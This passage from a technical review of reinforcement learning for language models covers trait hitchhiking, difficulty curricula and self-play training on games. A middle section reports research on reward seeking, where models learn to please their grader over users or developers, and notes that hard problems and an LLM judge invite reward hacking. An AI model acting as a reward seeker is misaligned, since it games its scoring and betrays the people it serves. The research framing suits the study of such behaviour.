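| Takes one stick, but two if two are left | 21.1 | 80% |
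| Perfect play | 18 | 100% |

Early in training, the observed reward is an excellent guide because the model's points and wins both rise as it learns to make legal moves. The model may then learn that taking one stick at a time prolongs the game, which raises its points but lowers its wins. If it later learns the special case at the end, its wins rise again. But perfect play scores fewer points than stalling, so further training on this reward would lead the model away from perfect play.

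The effect on the hidden reward has a simple formula. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, consider any *trait* that gives each prompt and reply a score, such as whether the reply flatters the user. An update multiplies the probability of each reply by some factor ω. The new average of the trait is the old average of ω times the trait score. Because probabilities add up to 1 before and after the update, ω itself has an average of 1. Subtracting the old average of the trait therefore leaves a covariance:

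change in average trait = covariance of ω and the trait score

This is the main part of the Price equation, which evolutionary biologists use to describe how natural selection changes a trait's average. A second term covers traits whose score for the same reply can change, such as a pattern in the model's internal activity.

Suppose the model opens the five-stick game by taking two sticks, the better opening, half the time. It writes "let me think" before 80% of those openings and 20% of the others, so the phrase appears in half its games. If an update raises the better opening from 50% to 60%, ω is 1.2 for games with that opening and 0.8 for the rest. The phrase then rises from 50% to 56% of games, even though nobody rewarded it and it didn't help win them. Soubki and colleagues call this *trait hitchhiking*.

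The hidden reward is also a trait in this sense. In the simplest case, where an update changes each reply's probability in proportion to its advantage, the hidden reward rises only if it has a positive covariance with the observed reward across the games the current policy plays. A designer who checks that covariance at the start of training learns little about its value later, because by then the model plays different games.

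Soubki and colleagues tested their equation on one-turn tasks, first with a small artificial policy that had 512 prompts and 16 actions for each. A trait that had no effect on the reward increased when it accompanied high-quality actions and decreased when it accompanied poor ones. They then trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small language model, on multiple-choice arithmetic. The prompt suggested an answer that was right between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the run. The reward depended only on whether the model's own answer was correct. The equation closely tracked how much wrong suggestions influenced the model over 100 updates.

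That is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the equation is a mathematical identity for traits of this kind. The experiment mainly shows that researchers can estimate the equation's terms from samples. The equation also requires the probabilities from after the update, so it can only explain a change once it has happened.

*Steepest Paths First* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning for reasoning, shows that a behaviour's covariance with reward can wrongly predict how training will change that behaviour, even though the trainer knows the rewards in advance. Training cannot adjust each reply separately because all replies depend on the same parameters. The study finds that one direction of change is 10 to 100 times as responsive as the bulk of the others. If length and reward rise together along that direction, training can lengthen answers even when longer answers have lower rewards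 across all samples.

### Why variety might favour reward seeking

A model can earn reward by playing well, without aiming for reward. A *reward seeker* instead tries to work out what its grader will reward and does that. It makes the same moves as an honest player except when the score is wrong.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make traits more or less common during training. These measurements let researchers test arguments about how traits spread, which had mostly been qualitative. Teun van der Weij developed the framework with colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, and they checked it empirically across reinforcement learning pipelines. Separately, *Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to study reward seeking in particular, and hypothesizes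 that more diverse training makes it more likely to emerge.

Simple arithmetic shows how this could happen. Suppose a model can succeed in a game through either a habit that works only in that game or a general strategy that works in all of them. The habit starts out 1,000 times as common as the general strategy. Each update on a game multiplies the odds of each, relative to unsuccessful play, by 1.01, and the general strategy keeps its gains from one game to the next. Training lasts 1,000 updates in total.

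With one game, the habit and the general strategy grow equally, so the habit stays 1,000 times as common. With two games, each habit gets only 500 updates while the general strategy still gets 1,000, so each habit ends up only about 7 times as common as the general strategy. With ten games, the general strategy ends up almost 8 times as common as any single habit, and with a hundred games, 19 times as common.

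The result depends heavily on the assumption that gains transfer completely. If learning to seek reward in Wordle didn't encourage it in chess, variety would give reward seeking no advantage. In the *Physics of RL* model, reward seeking can start out rarer and still dominate if the training is diverse enough. The diversity needed, plotted against starting frequency, is roughly a straight line when both are on logarithmic scales, so each tenfold drop in starting frequency would require multiplying the diversity by roughly the same factor.

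This reasoning predicts but does not show that, in training on hundreds of games, habits specific to one game would matter less and general strategies more. Designers mostly want this. Reward seeking is a general strategy, but so are reading the rules carefully and planning several moves ahead, and nothing in the arithmetic gives reward seeking an advantage over them. If every game scores play correctly, a reward seeker would do no better than a model that simply tries to win. If a few games have exploitable scores, it would earn more in those and the same in the rest, so even a small share of flawed games could lead training to favour reward seeking.

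Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward seeking as one of a family of motives that training could favour equally, but says it is far from certain that any of them will arise. It adds that some training techniques may help well-intentioned models score nearly as well as models with these motives.

Measurements of reward seeking in language models have given mixed results so far. In July 2026, Højmark and colleagues at Apollo and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers another, and later versions more often did what the grader wanted. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate this with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after training on verifiable rewards, and did not find the effect. This suggests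 that training on verifiable rewards doesn't always produce reward seeking, but the models and their training differ in too many ways for it to show that the o3 result was wrong.

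## Training experiments with adjustable difficulty

A model trained with GRPO learns only from starting positions where its results vary, so it may learn a lot from a game early in training and nothing from the same game later. The obvious remedy is to make the game harder as the model improves. A *curriculum* is a rule for choosing which tasks or difficulty levels to train on next. Since 2025, researchers have compared several curricula in controlled training runs. Most of these experiments use one-turn puzzles, and only a few use tasks with many turns.

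### Settings that make a game harder

A designer can enlarge the board, add disks to the Tower of Hanoi, scramble a Rubik's cube with more turns, or allow fewer guesses in Wordle. The designer can also change the *horizon*, the number of turns before an episode ends. (A stronger opponent makes a game harder too, and self-play relies on this.)

Some of these settings work as expected. Moving a tower of n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so three disks take 7 moves and ten disks take 1,023. The same short procedure solves both, but the larger tower gives the model more chances to make a mistake. If it gets each move right 99.9% of the time, it solves three disks 99% of the time and ten disks 36%.

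Often, though, a larger setting doesn't make a game harder. When a program scrambles a Rubik's cube at random, the second turn has a 1 in 18 chance of undoing the first. Any position can be solved in 20 turns or fewer, so beyond some point more scrambling doesn't make the puzzle harder. A bigger Minesweeper board with the same number of mines has fewer mines near each square, which makes most squares easier to work out. In the sticks game, the first player can always win from a pile of 50 but loses from 51 against a perfect opponent.

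A difficulty setting can also make it impossible to win every game. Suppose a player has to find a number between 1 and 100 and learns after each guess whether to go higher or lower. Seven guesses are always enough, but with six, even the best strategy finds only 63 of the 100 numbers, so training cannot raise the win rate above 63%.

*Reasoning Gym* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) is a library of over 100 task generators, each with a program that checks the answers. The tasks include algebra, graph problems, logic puzzles and common games. Some parameters control difficulty directly, such as the number of nodes in a graph or letters in a word. Other parameters change the structure of a problem, such as its number of dimensions, or only its style, such as the names of its variables. The difficulty of a task also depends on the model.

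The researchers tested finished models on an easy and a hard configuration of each task. On geometry, accuracy fell by 33.1 percentage points from the easy to the hard configuration for OpenAI's o3-mini, but by only 11.8 for DeepSeek-R1. On algorithmic tasks, the two models' accuracy fell by similar amounts, 25.6 and 27.9 points. The same change of settings can therefore affect one model much more than another.

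### Raising the level as accuracy rises

Stojanovski and colleagues also tried a simple curriculum. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to spell words backwards, starting with three-letter words and adding a letter whenever the model's performance over 20 training steps exceeded 70%. They trained a second model on words of all lengths from the start. The model with the curriculum learned faster and performed better at the end of training, even on the longest words. However, few tasks have a difficulty setting as clear as word length.

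*RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to 400 hand-built, one-turn environments. They include sorting, multiplication, Sudoku and problems adapted from programming contests, which the model has to solve without running code. The researchers designed the levels so that anyone who can solve a higher one can also solve the lower ones. For example, adding a smaller number to the front of a list of ten makes a list of eleven, so a method that sorts eleven numbers can also sort ten. This ordering is sensible, but a language model won't necessarily use the trick and may still fail on a particular list of ten.

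Each environment has its own range of levels, which moves as follows:

1. The range starts at level 0, the easiest.
2. For each new problem, the trainer picks an environment at random, then a level at random from that environment's range.
3. The trainer counts correct and incorrect answers, but only at the top level of the range.
4. Once it has enough answers, by default eight problems' worth of rollouts, it calculates the accuracy. If this is at least 90%, the top of the range rises by one level.
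5. If the range now covers more than four levels, the lowest one drops out.
6. The counts go back to zero, whether or not the range has moved.

The 90% threshold is cautious. Once the range covers four levels, the model has scored at least 90% on three of them. If answers are marked only right or wrong, at most about 57% of groups of eight rollouts from those three levels will contain both right and wrong answers. The trainer replaces groups with identical rewards with new problems, so the main drawback is extra computing. A bigger weakness is that the range never moves down, even if the model forgets how to solve the problems in it.

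To test the rule, Zeng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Base on sorting and, separately, on multiplication. They compared the moving range with three fixed ranges (levels 0 to 1, 0 to 20 and 0 to 100). With the narrowest range, the model mastered all the problems and the share of useful ones fell to zero. With the wider fixed ranges, some problems stayed useful, but far fewer than with the moving range. On new problems from levels 0 to 19, the model trained with the moving range matched or beat those trained with fixed ranges, even though the 0-to-20 range was almost identical to the test's.

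The widest difficulty range was a weak baseline, at least for sorting. A list at level d has roughly 3 × 1.1ᵈ numbers, or about 20 at level 20 but more than 40,000 at level 100. A model that spends most of its training on problems it has almost no chance of solving will learn slowly.

A test with 256 environments at once is more informative, because a designer using fixed ranges would have to choose 256 of them. Zeng and colleagues compared moving ranges with a fixed range of 0 to 20 for every environment. The moving ranges gave all four models tested higher accuracy on 50 environments that were not part of training. But after 400 steps, the moving ranges had reached top levels between 0 and 12, depending on the environment. The fixed range therefore included many levels that the models never reached with the moving ranges, and a lower fixed range might have done better.

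The largest reported gains came from training that changed other things besides difficulty. Zeng and colleagues took ProRL-1.5B-v2, a small reasoning model that had stopped improving on its original 136,000 training problems, and trained it on all 400 environments. Its average score on six mathematics, coding and logic benchmarks rose by 3.37 percentage points in about 1,100 GPU hours, while continuing the original training for 3,600 GPU hours added 0.49 points. New problems would probably have helped even at a fixed difficulty, because the model had stopped improving on the old ones.

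In another comparison, both runs started from OpenThinker3-1.5B, which had not yet been trained by reinforcement learning for reasoning. Training on the environments led to scores about 2 points higher than training on DeepMath-103K, a fixed collection of mathematics problems. Variety may also account for some of this difference, because Zeng and colleagues found that results on unfamiliar environments improved with each increase in the number of training environments, from 1 to 4, 16 and 256.

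### Steering towards a target accuracy

Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *SCALER*, use a rule that can also lower the difficulty. After each training step, it updates an environment's difficulty score:

new difficulty = old difficulty + β × (accuracy − target)

Here β sets how quickly the difficulty changes, and the difficulty must stay between 0 and the environment's highest level. Suppose the target is 50%, β is 1 and the difficulty is 2.0. If the model gets 80% of its answers right, the difficulty rises to 2.3. If it then gets only 30% right, the difficulty falls to 2.1.

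An environment can only produce problems at whole-number levels, so the trainer mixes problems from two levels to reach a fractional difficulty. For ten problems at difficulty 2.3, it takes seven from level 2 and three from level 3. In the main experiments, however, each environment supplied only one problem per step, so the formula rounded the difficulty to the nearest level. Accuracy was also based on only eight answers to that problem, which made it a noisy measure.

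SCALER also chooses which environments to use. It trains on 64 at a time and fits a straight line to each one's difficulty over the last ten steps. It returns an environment to the pool and substitutes another if the line is flat or falling, if the model gets every answer wrong for five steps in a row, or if the environment stays at the highest level for five steps. SCALER can therefore replace an environment whose difficulty is just right, because a model that keeps hitting the target accuracy produces a flat line. Xu and colleagues accept this because they want to move on from environments where progress has stalled, and the same environment can return later.

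The researchers used a language model to turn programming-contest problems into 2,739 one-turn environments. Most have a size setting, such as the length of a list, but a larger size doesn't always make the intended problem harder. In one example, the model can flip the signs of numbers at the beginning and end of a list, and has to find the largest possible sum. The generator printed in the paper produces only positive numbers, so the best choice is always to flip nothing. A higher level at most gives the model a longer list to add up, and levels 2 and 3 produce lists of the same length.

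Xu and colleagues trained two small models this way and compared them with models trained on two fixed collections of mathematics problems, MATH and DeepMath. On Qwen3-4B-Base, SCALER averaged 54.25% across five benchmarks, against 52.04% for MATH and 51.08% for DeepMath. It did not score highest on every benchmark. On MATH-500, for example, it scored 84.4%, against 86.2% and 86.6% for the two collections. On the smaller Qwen3-1.7B-Base, its average was only about 1 point higher than the better collection's, and it trailed on two of the three mathematics benchmarks.

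These comparisons change the type of problem as well as its difficulty. A better test of the difficulty rule is to remove it and keep the environments. Average accuracy was lower when Xu and colleagues chose levels at random instead, and also when they kept the rule but stopped replacing stalled environments.

### Searching without a fixed order of difficulty

RLVE and SCALER both rely on someone having already put the levels in order of difficulty. Faro, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Learning*, do not rely on such an ordering, because a generator's settings can interact. In Countdown, for example, the player combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. An extra number gives the player more combinations to search but can also create new ways to reach the target. Changing the allowed operations or the size of the target also changes the difficulty.

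Their method treats every combination of settings as a separate level and measures how useful each one is from the model's own results. For each problem, it calculates a quantity that Faro and colleagues call *regret*:

regret = (1 if any rollout succeeded, otherwise 0) − success rate

With eight rollouts, the regret is 0.875 for one success, 0.5 for four, and 0 for eight or none. The average regret is highest when the model succeeds about 26% of the time, so the method favours problems somewhat harder than those the model solves half the time.

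Training starts with a collection of levels spread evenly across the possible settings. At each step, the trainer picks mostly levels with high regret, along with some it hasn't tried for a while. It replaces a few of these with random levels and slightly changes one setting in some of the others, most often those where the model succeeds between 5% and 95% of the time. The trainer adds the new levels to the collection and, when the collection is full, removes the levels with the lowest priority. Nobody has to specify whether a change makes a level harder, because the trainer can tell from the next results whether the new level is useful.

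Faro and colleagues tested this on five one-turn tasks from Reasoning Gym, with four random seeds. In their version of Sokoban, the model writes out the whole solution at once instead of seeing the board after each move. The alternatives included random selection and several rules for choosing among existing levels.

| Task and model | Training steps | Frontier Learning | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
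| Countdown, Qwen3-4B-Base | 200 | 50.9% | 44.7% |
| Countdown, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 200 | 39.2% | 33.8% |
| Sokoban, Qwen3-4B | 200 | 45.2% | 41.1% |
| Decimal arithmetic, Qwen3-4B-Base | 200 | 34.7% | 31.0% |
| Dice probabilities, Qwen3-4B-Base | 500 | 71.8% | 33.3% |
| Largest island in a grid, Olmo3-7B-Instruct | 500 | 73.7% | 52.0% |

The large gains came from longer training. On dice probabilities, the alternatives stopped improving after 100 to 200 steps, while Frontier Learning kept improving until the end. It reached 72.6% on hard problems, where the standard alternatives stayed below 5.5%.

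The dice experiment also shows that careful selection from a fixed set of levels achieved almost nothing by itself. Choosing levels at random gave an accuracy of 31.9%, choosing those with the highest regret gave 31.2%, and the rule from Cai and colleagues, which favours a success rate of 25%, gave 33.2%. Adding random new levels to the regret-based method raised its accuracy only to 33.5%, but adding slightly changed versions of existing levels raised it to 62.5%. The useful new levels were probably close to ones the model could already solve some of the time.

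The gains were smaller on Sokoban and decimal arithmetic. On Sokoban, most of the improvement came from easier puzzles, and the harder ones remained largely unproductive. On the hardest decimal arithmetic, all the methods did about equally well. This fits how the method works, since a level that the model never solves has zero regret and gives the search no signal.

### When does a curriculum beat ordinary training?

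Two studies from October 2026 compared curricula with ordinary GRPO. The first, by Pant and colleagues, trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on Countdown problems with two to five numbers. One curriculum moved from easy to hard on a fixed schedule. The other followed a similar path but tested the model every 100 steps. It sped up when the model was ahead of schedule, slowed down when it was behind, and brought back more easy problems when the model had started to forget them.

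| Random seed | Ordinary GRPO | Fixed schedule | Adaptive schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 43.2% | 44.5% | 45.8% |
| 43 | 47.0% | 41.9% | 58.9% |
| 44 | 7.7% | 19.2% | 25.1% |
| 1 | 7.7% | 34.3% | 39.9% |
| Average | 26.4% | 35.0% | 42.4% |

Ordinary GRPO failed almost completely on two of the four seeds. On the other two, it averaged 45.1%, slightly better than the fixed schedule's 43.2%. The fixed schedule's overall advantage therefore came entirely from avoiding those failures. Avoiding them is useful because researchers can't predict which runs will fail, but this result doesn't show that easy-to-hard training improves a run that is already going well.

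The adaptive schedule beat the fixed one on every seed, but more than half of its average lead came from seed 43. The gap was largest on problems with three numbers, where the adaptive schedule reached 52.3% and the fixed one 40.8%. With five numbers, the figures were 11.5% and 9.7%. Pant and colleagues do not claim that the differences are statistically significant. In one set of runs, the adaptive schedule took 12.9 hours, the fixed schedule 11.5 and ordinary GRPO 10.8.

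The second study, *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far* (Li, Chen and Lu, 2026), trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on school mathematics problems from the GSM8K collection. It used only problems within a chosen band of difficulty, measured by how many of eight answers the model got right. One version always used medium problems, with three to five correct answers. Another started with easier problems and moved through five bands.

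Always training on medium problems gave 64.49% test accuracy, almost the same as ordinary GRPO's 64.44%. The staged version reached 65.91% in its fourth band, where the model got two to four of the eight answers right. It then fell to 64.05% after 100 more updates in the hardest band, where the model got one to three right. The same pattern appeared with all three seeds.

Training on the problems with the most varied results therefore didn't beat ordinary training, even though those problems should give GRPO the strongest signal. The 25% success rate that Cai and colleagues' rule favours is in the middle of the band where accuracy fell. This doesn't rule out 25% as a target, because the two results come from very different tasks and the model reached that band only after training on the other bands. But it suggests that a formula for the most informative problem won't reliably identify the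 best one for training. Making problems too difficult may also encourage reward hacking, because a model that can't win honestly can increase its reward more by exploiting a flaw in the scoring.

A much simpler curriculum did nearly as well. Li and colleagues sorted the problems from easy to hard before training and never changed the order, which gave 65.22%. On two of the three seeds, the staged version solved only three and five more of the 1,319 test problems. However, the comparison favored the simpler methods, because the researchers used the best test score from each of those runs but chose the staged version's result without looking at the test scores.

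The fixed order did well even though its difficulty estimates went out of date. Of 270 problems that were of medium difficulty at the start of an ordinary GRPO run, only 56 were still medium at the end. The ranking of problems by difficulty changed much less, with a correlation of 0.81 between the first and last rankings, so training in the original order would still have put mostly easier problems first.

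Li and colleagues also found that 53% of problems changed direction at least once, becoming easier and then harder or the reverse. They counted any change of at least 12.5 percentage points. Some of these changes are probably noise, because the measured success rate on a problem with a constant true rate of 50% would typically vary by about that much between two tests of 32 answers. When they counted only changes of 25 points or more, the share fell to 5%.

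### Longer episodes

Games with many turns have an adjustable horizon, or limit on the number of turns, which one-turn puzzles lack. A higher limit gives the player more chances to finish but can make training harder. *AgentGym-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) showed this on a task where the model answers questions by searching repeatedly. With a limit of ten turns, the model explored more, but training became unstable and the model often ended up repeating useless actions. With five turns, training was stable, but the model couldn't solve problems that needed more searching.

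The solution was to start with a low turn limit and raise it in stages. In the main version, the limit rose from five turns to eight and then to ten, changing every 100 training steps. On the search task, a model with 7 billion parameters reached 38.3% with this schedule and 34.0% without it. Other schedules gave between 36.8% and 39.1%, so the exact limits and timing didn't matter much.

The schedule also improved on ordinary GRPO in two game-like environments. In BabyAI, a set of navigation tasks in a grid, it raised the score from 92.2% to 96.7%, helping about as much as on the search task. In TextCraft, where the model follows recipes to make items, it raised the score only from 89% to 91%. Most of the nearly 50-point gain that Xi and colleagues mention on TextCraft therefore seems to come from reinforcement learning in general.

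This schedule is fixed in advance and doesn't respond to the model's results. It also changes only how long the model can play, not the game itself. None of these experiments shows what would happen if a rule like RLVE's controlled the board size or the number of pieces in a game with many turns.

### Difficulty and the learning rate in Snake

Other training choices can matter as much as the curriculum. Creus Castanyer and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B separately on three difficulty levels of Snake. They varied the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, and the number of rollouts in each group. Every run was limited to 6,144 rollouts, which allowed 192 updates with groups of 32 but only 12 with groups of 512.

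At the lowest learning rate, 10⁻⁶, the model improved slowly and group size made little difference. At 5 × 10⁻⁶, the smaller groups did much better. With groups of 32, the final return on the easy level was 0.900, compared with 0.587 at the lower rate, and the medium and hard levels showed similar gains. At the higher rates of 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴, returns collapsed towards zero.

The best combination of settings varied with the difficulty level. A learning rate that suits easy games may be too high or too low for hard ones, so a curriculum tested at only one rate may score higher just because that rate suits its mix of levels. In Snake, the change in learning rate raised the return on the easy level by 0.313. A fair comparison of curricula would tune the learning rate separately for each one and for ordinary training.

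## Training experiments with self-play

In self-play, the opponent sets the difficulty because it improves whenever the model does. Researchers don't have to design levels or write a strong opponent, and they don't need a way to tell which level suits the model, as they would with any curriculum.

*SPADE* (2026) traces self-play training to TD-Gammon, a backgammon program from the early 1990s, and lists SPAG among the early attempts with language models. In SPAG, which Cheng and colleagues introduced in 2024, one model played both sides of Adversarial Taboo, a word game in which one player tries to make the other say a secret word. SPAG used only this game and trained the model on matches collected beforehand.

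### One model in both seats

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, instead updated the model continually as it played. They used three two-player zero-sum games from TextArena: tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a simple negotiation. Kuhn poker has only three cards, and each player gets one. In the negotiation, the players trade resources such as wood and wheat, which they value differently. Training works as follows:

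1. The trainer picks one of the games and the engine sets it up.
2. The model reads the state and which seat it is playing, writes some reasoning and gives a move. The harness passes only the move to the engine. The same model then plays the other seat, and so on in turn.
3. At the end, the engine gives the winner +1 and the loser −1, or both players 0 for a draw. There are no rewards during the game.
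4. The trainer keeps a running average of the returns for each game and seat, which makes six averages. It moves the relevant average 5% of the way towards the new return, then subtracts it from that return to get the advantage.
5. REINFORCE makes everything the model wrote in that seat, including its reasoning, more or less likely in proportion to the advantage.

Liu and colleagues call the fourth step *role-conditioned advantage estimation*. Suppose the first player in tic-tac-toe has an expected return of +0.4, so the second player's is −0.4. A win from the first seat then has an advantage of 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, while a win from the second seat, which is harder to achieve, has an advantage of 1.4. A loss has an advantage of −1.4 from the first seat and −0.6 from the second. (SPIRAL updates the average before subtracting it, which makes every advantage 5% smaller, so the two wins would actually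 get 0.57 and 1.33.)

Unlike GRPO, this method doesn't replay the same deal several times. A poker player who wins with the best card therefore gets the same advantage as one who wins from the same seat with the worst card, and the luck averages out only over many games.

### What the models gained

Liu and colleagues trained each model for 400 steps of 128 samples and tested it on eight one-turn reasoning benchmarks. None of the eight involved games, and six were in mathematics. For comparison, they trained other copies to imitate 25,000 winning games from a larger model, Qwen3-32B, playing against itself.

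| Model | Before training | Imitation | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Self-play beat imitation for every model, and for Qwen3-4B-Base the lead held across three random seeds. Roughly doubling the number of games used for imitation made almost no difference to its results. Only base models, which had not yet learned to follow instructions, gained much from self-play. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained 2.0 points, and the DeepSeek model, which had already learned to reason, gained 1.4. Some of the base models' gains may therefore have come from learning how to present an answer. Ordinary reinforcement learning on about 12,000 mathematics problems did slightly better than self-play,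 raising Qwen3-4B-Base to 46.0. Adding self-play to that training raised it to about 48.

Before training, Qwen3-4B-Base played tic-tac-toe and poker worse than a player making random moves. Its self-play games lasted 1.7 moves on average, which suggests that many ended with an illegal first move. After training, they lasted more than nine. Its average win rate against Gemini-2.0-Flash rose from 18% to 47%, compared with 39% for imitation training. Some of that improvement must have come from learning to make legal moves. An instruction-tuned model averaged 49% in the same comparison, so self-play brought the base model roughly to the level of an ordinary chat model.

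The training carried over to harder versions of the three games, such as tic-tac-toe on a 5×5 board. The self-play model won 36% of these games on average, the imitation model 18% and the untrained model 11%.

### When the model stopped reasoning

Qwen3-4B-Base stopped writing out its reasoning when it was trained without separate averages for each seat. Its replies shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, often just a move such as "bet", and its mathematics score fell from 35% to 12%. With the separate averages, its replies stayed at 1,300 to 1,500 characters and its scores rose. Liu and colleagues give three different times for the collapse, around steps 100, 150 and 200.

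The failed run used plain REINFORCE, which has no baseline. In a zero-sum game, this is almost the same as using one average return as the baseline for both seats, because the two players' returns always sum to zero. The experiment is therefore a fair test of giving each seat its own baseline.

Liu and colleagues blame noisy updates. If the first player usually wins, most updates reinforce whatever the model writes when it plays first and discourage whatever it writes when it plays second. These effects cancel out over many games but add noise in the meantime.

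However, separating the seats doesn't remove much of this noise. In a game without draws where the first player's expected return is +0.4, it reduces the average squared advantage from 1 to 0.84. By the end of training, the first player won 62% of SPIRAL's self-play games, which corresponds to an expected return of about +0.25 and a reduction of only 6%. Individual games may have been more lopsided than this average, but it's unclear why such a small reduction would determine whether the model keeps reasoning.

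### Adding cooperation and credit for each turn

*MARSHAL* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) also used a separate baseline for each seat, but added a cooperative game. It trained Qwen3-4B, which could already reason, on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a small version of Hanabi, a cooperative game in which each player sees the other's cards but not their own, and the two share a score.

MARSHAL also changes how turns get credit, giving each turn the sum of the rewards from that turn onwards, minus the average for that seat. In Hanabi, both players get a point whenever either plays a correct card. If they play correct cards on turns two and five, turn three gets credit only for the card on turn five. In tic-tac-toe, the result comes at the end, so every turn still gets credit for the whole result. The change can affect training there only through MARSHAL's smaller rewards for valid and concise replies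 and its penalty for invalid ones.

Yuan and colleagues call both the turn-level credit and the separate seats essential, but their tests gave mixed results. When they removed turn-level credit from a model trained on tic-tac-toe, its score on small Hanabi fell from 50 to 35, while its score in the second seat of Kuhn poker rose from 3 to 28. Combining the seats lowered many scores and raised a few. It had little effect on the model trained on Hanabi, where both players usually get similar returns. Yuan and colleagues did not report a collapse like SPIRAL's. Starting from a model that already reasoned well may have made training more stable.

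The model trained on all three games improved by up to 28.7% on harder games that it had not practised. Working alone on seven one-turn reasoning benchmarks, it averaged 62.8%, compared with 60.7% before training and 63.8% for a model trained with SPIRAL. MARSHAL did better when several copies worked together:

| Setting | Qwen3-4B | SPIRAL | MARSHAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model alone | 60.7 | 63.8 | 62.8 |
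| Copies debating | 72.5 | 73.4 | 76.0 |
| Copies cooperating | 79.1 | 80.1 | 82.2 |

When several copies worked together, the largest gain on a single benchmark was 10 points on the 2024 AIME, or three of its 30 problems.

### Self-play or a fixed opponent

Liu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Base on Kuhn poker against fixed opponents. Self-play on poker alone raised its reasoning average from 34.0 to 43.4. Training against Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite left it at 33.4, and training against Mistral-Small-3 lowered it to 29.6. Training collapsed against an opponent that moved at random.

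They conclude that the model learned to exploit its fixed opponents instead of learning to reason. Their evidence is that its win rate against Gemini rose from 0% to 62.5%, while the self-play model's win rate against its own recent versions stayed between 50% and 53%. But ordinary learning would also raise the win rate, and any model should win about half its games against a near copy of itself. Saturation, where nearly all games end the same way and leave the model little to learn from, doesn't explain the missing gains late in training, because results vary almost as much at a win rate of 62.5% as at 50%. It may explain a slow start, since the model was still winning no games at step 16.

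MARSHAL's version of this test gives better evidence of overfitting. Yuan and colleagues trained one model on tic-tac-toe against a fixed expert and another by self-play. When moving first, the expert-trained model scored 88 on tic-tac-toe and the self-play model scored 75. On Connect Four, which neither had practised, the self-play model did better, scoring 31 to the expert-trained model's 20. A third model, trained on poker against a fixed expert, scored exactly zero on every other game, which looks more like a failure to give readable moves than bad strategy.

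A fixed opponent doesn't always produce such narrow learning. In He and colleagues' main run, training against a fixed copy of Gemma also improved play in unfamiliar hidden-role games.

### Judging the reasoning as well as the result

A model can win at poker by learning that a king beats a queen, which is no use in mathematics. Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *STRATAGEM*, try to favour reasoning that would also work elsewhere, such as listing the possible cases and calculating an expected value. They start with SPIRAL's advantage and change it as follows:

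new advantage = game advantage × φ + 0.2 × ψ

GPT-4 scores the episode, and φ and ψ are computed from its scores. The factor φ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how abstract and well structured the reasoning is. The term ψ runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether the reasoning deepens, adapts and stays coherent over the game. Suppose a player wins from the first seat with a game advantage of 0.6, and its reasoning gets φ = 0.525 and ψ = 0.75. The new advantage is 0.6 × 0.525 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.465.

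The formula penalises a loss more when the player's reasoning is more abstract. A player that loses from the same seat with fully abstract reasoning (φ = 1) receives the whole penalty of −1.4, apart from any adjustment for ψ, while one that loses using only game-specific tricks (φ = 0) receives no penalty. Because the multiplication also makes a win count for more when the reasoning is abstract, it favours abstraction only if abstract reasoning wins more often.

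Using GPT-4 as a judge also means the reward no longer comes entirely from a program, so the model could learn to write text that merely sounds abstract.

Feng and colleagues used STRATAGEM to train Qwen3-4B-Base on SPIRAL's three games. The model's score rose from 10% to 20% on the 2024 AIME and from 50% to 60% on AMC-23, another mathematics competition. On the MATH500 benchmark it reached 76%. Their rerun of SPIRAL scored 45% on AMC-23, below the untrained model, and about 71% on MATH500. STRATAGEM beat that rerun but not the results Liu and colleagues had reported for SPIRAL, which were 61.6% on AMC-23 and 78.2% on MATH500. Differences in testing may account for some of this, so it isn't clear that the extra scoring helped.

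### Learning from another player's search

A language model that learns from its own games starts with poor examples. In *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026) have small game-playing networks do the self-play instead. These networks use search, trying out possible moves and replies before choosing one. For each position, the researchers record the chosen move, an alternative and their likely consequences. They check the record by replaying it in the game engine, then turn it into text.

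The language model is trained on about 15,600 such examples from four board games. In the more successful version, the model writes its own answer to a position, while a frozen copy of the original model also receives the search record. Training moves the model's probability for each token towards the frozen copy's. This is a form of imitation, and the language model receives no reward from the game.

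For Qwen3-4B-Base, this training raised the average on six mathematics benchmarks from 24.1 to 36.6, and the win rate on unfamiliar board games from 15% to 45%. The win rates may be unreliable, because the same model's average score, which counts a draw as half a win, was only 39.9%. That score can't be lower than the win rate if both figures cover the same games.

Molfetta and colleagues also trained the model on the moves of a simple rule-based player that used no search. This raised the mathematics average to 33.9, so about four-fifths of the gain didn't require search or self-play. Other models gained much less in mathematics. Qwen3-8B rose from 48.3 to 51.4 with its reasoning mode off and from 74.9 to 75.0 with it on, while Llama-3.1-8B fell from 19.5 to 19.2. With reasoning on, Qwen3-8B's win rate at unfamiliar games still rose from 54% to 63%.

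Adding game variants with different scoring, movement or winning conditions also raised Qwen3-4B-Base's mathematics average, to 39.2, with the same number of training steps.

### Conventions that only work with a copy

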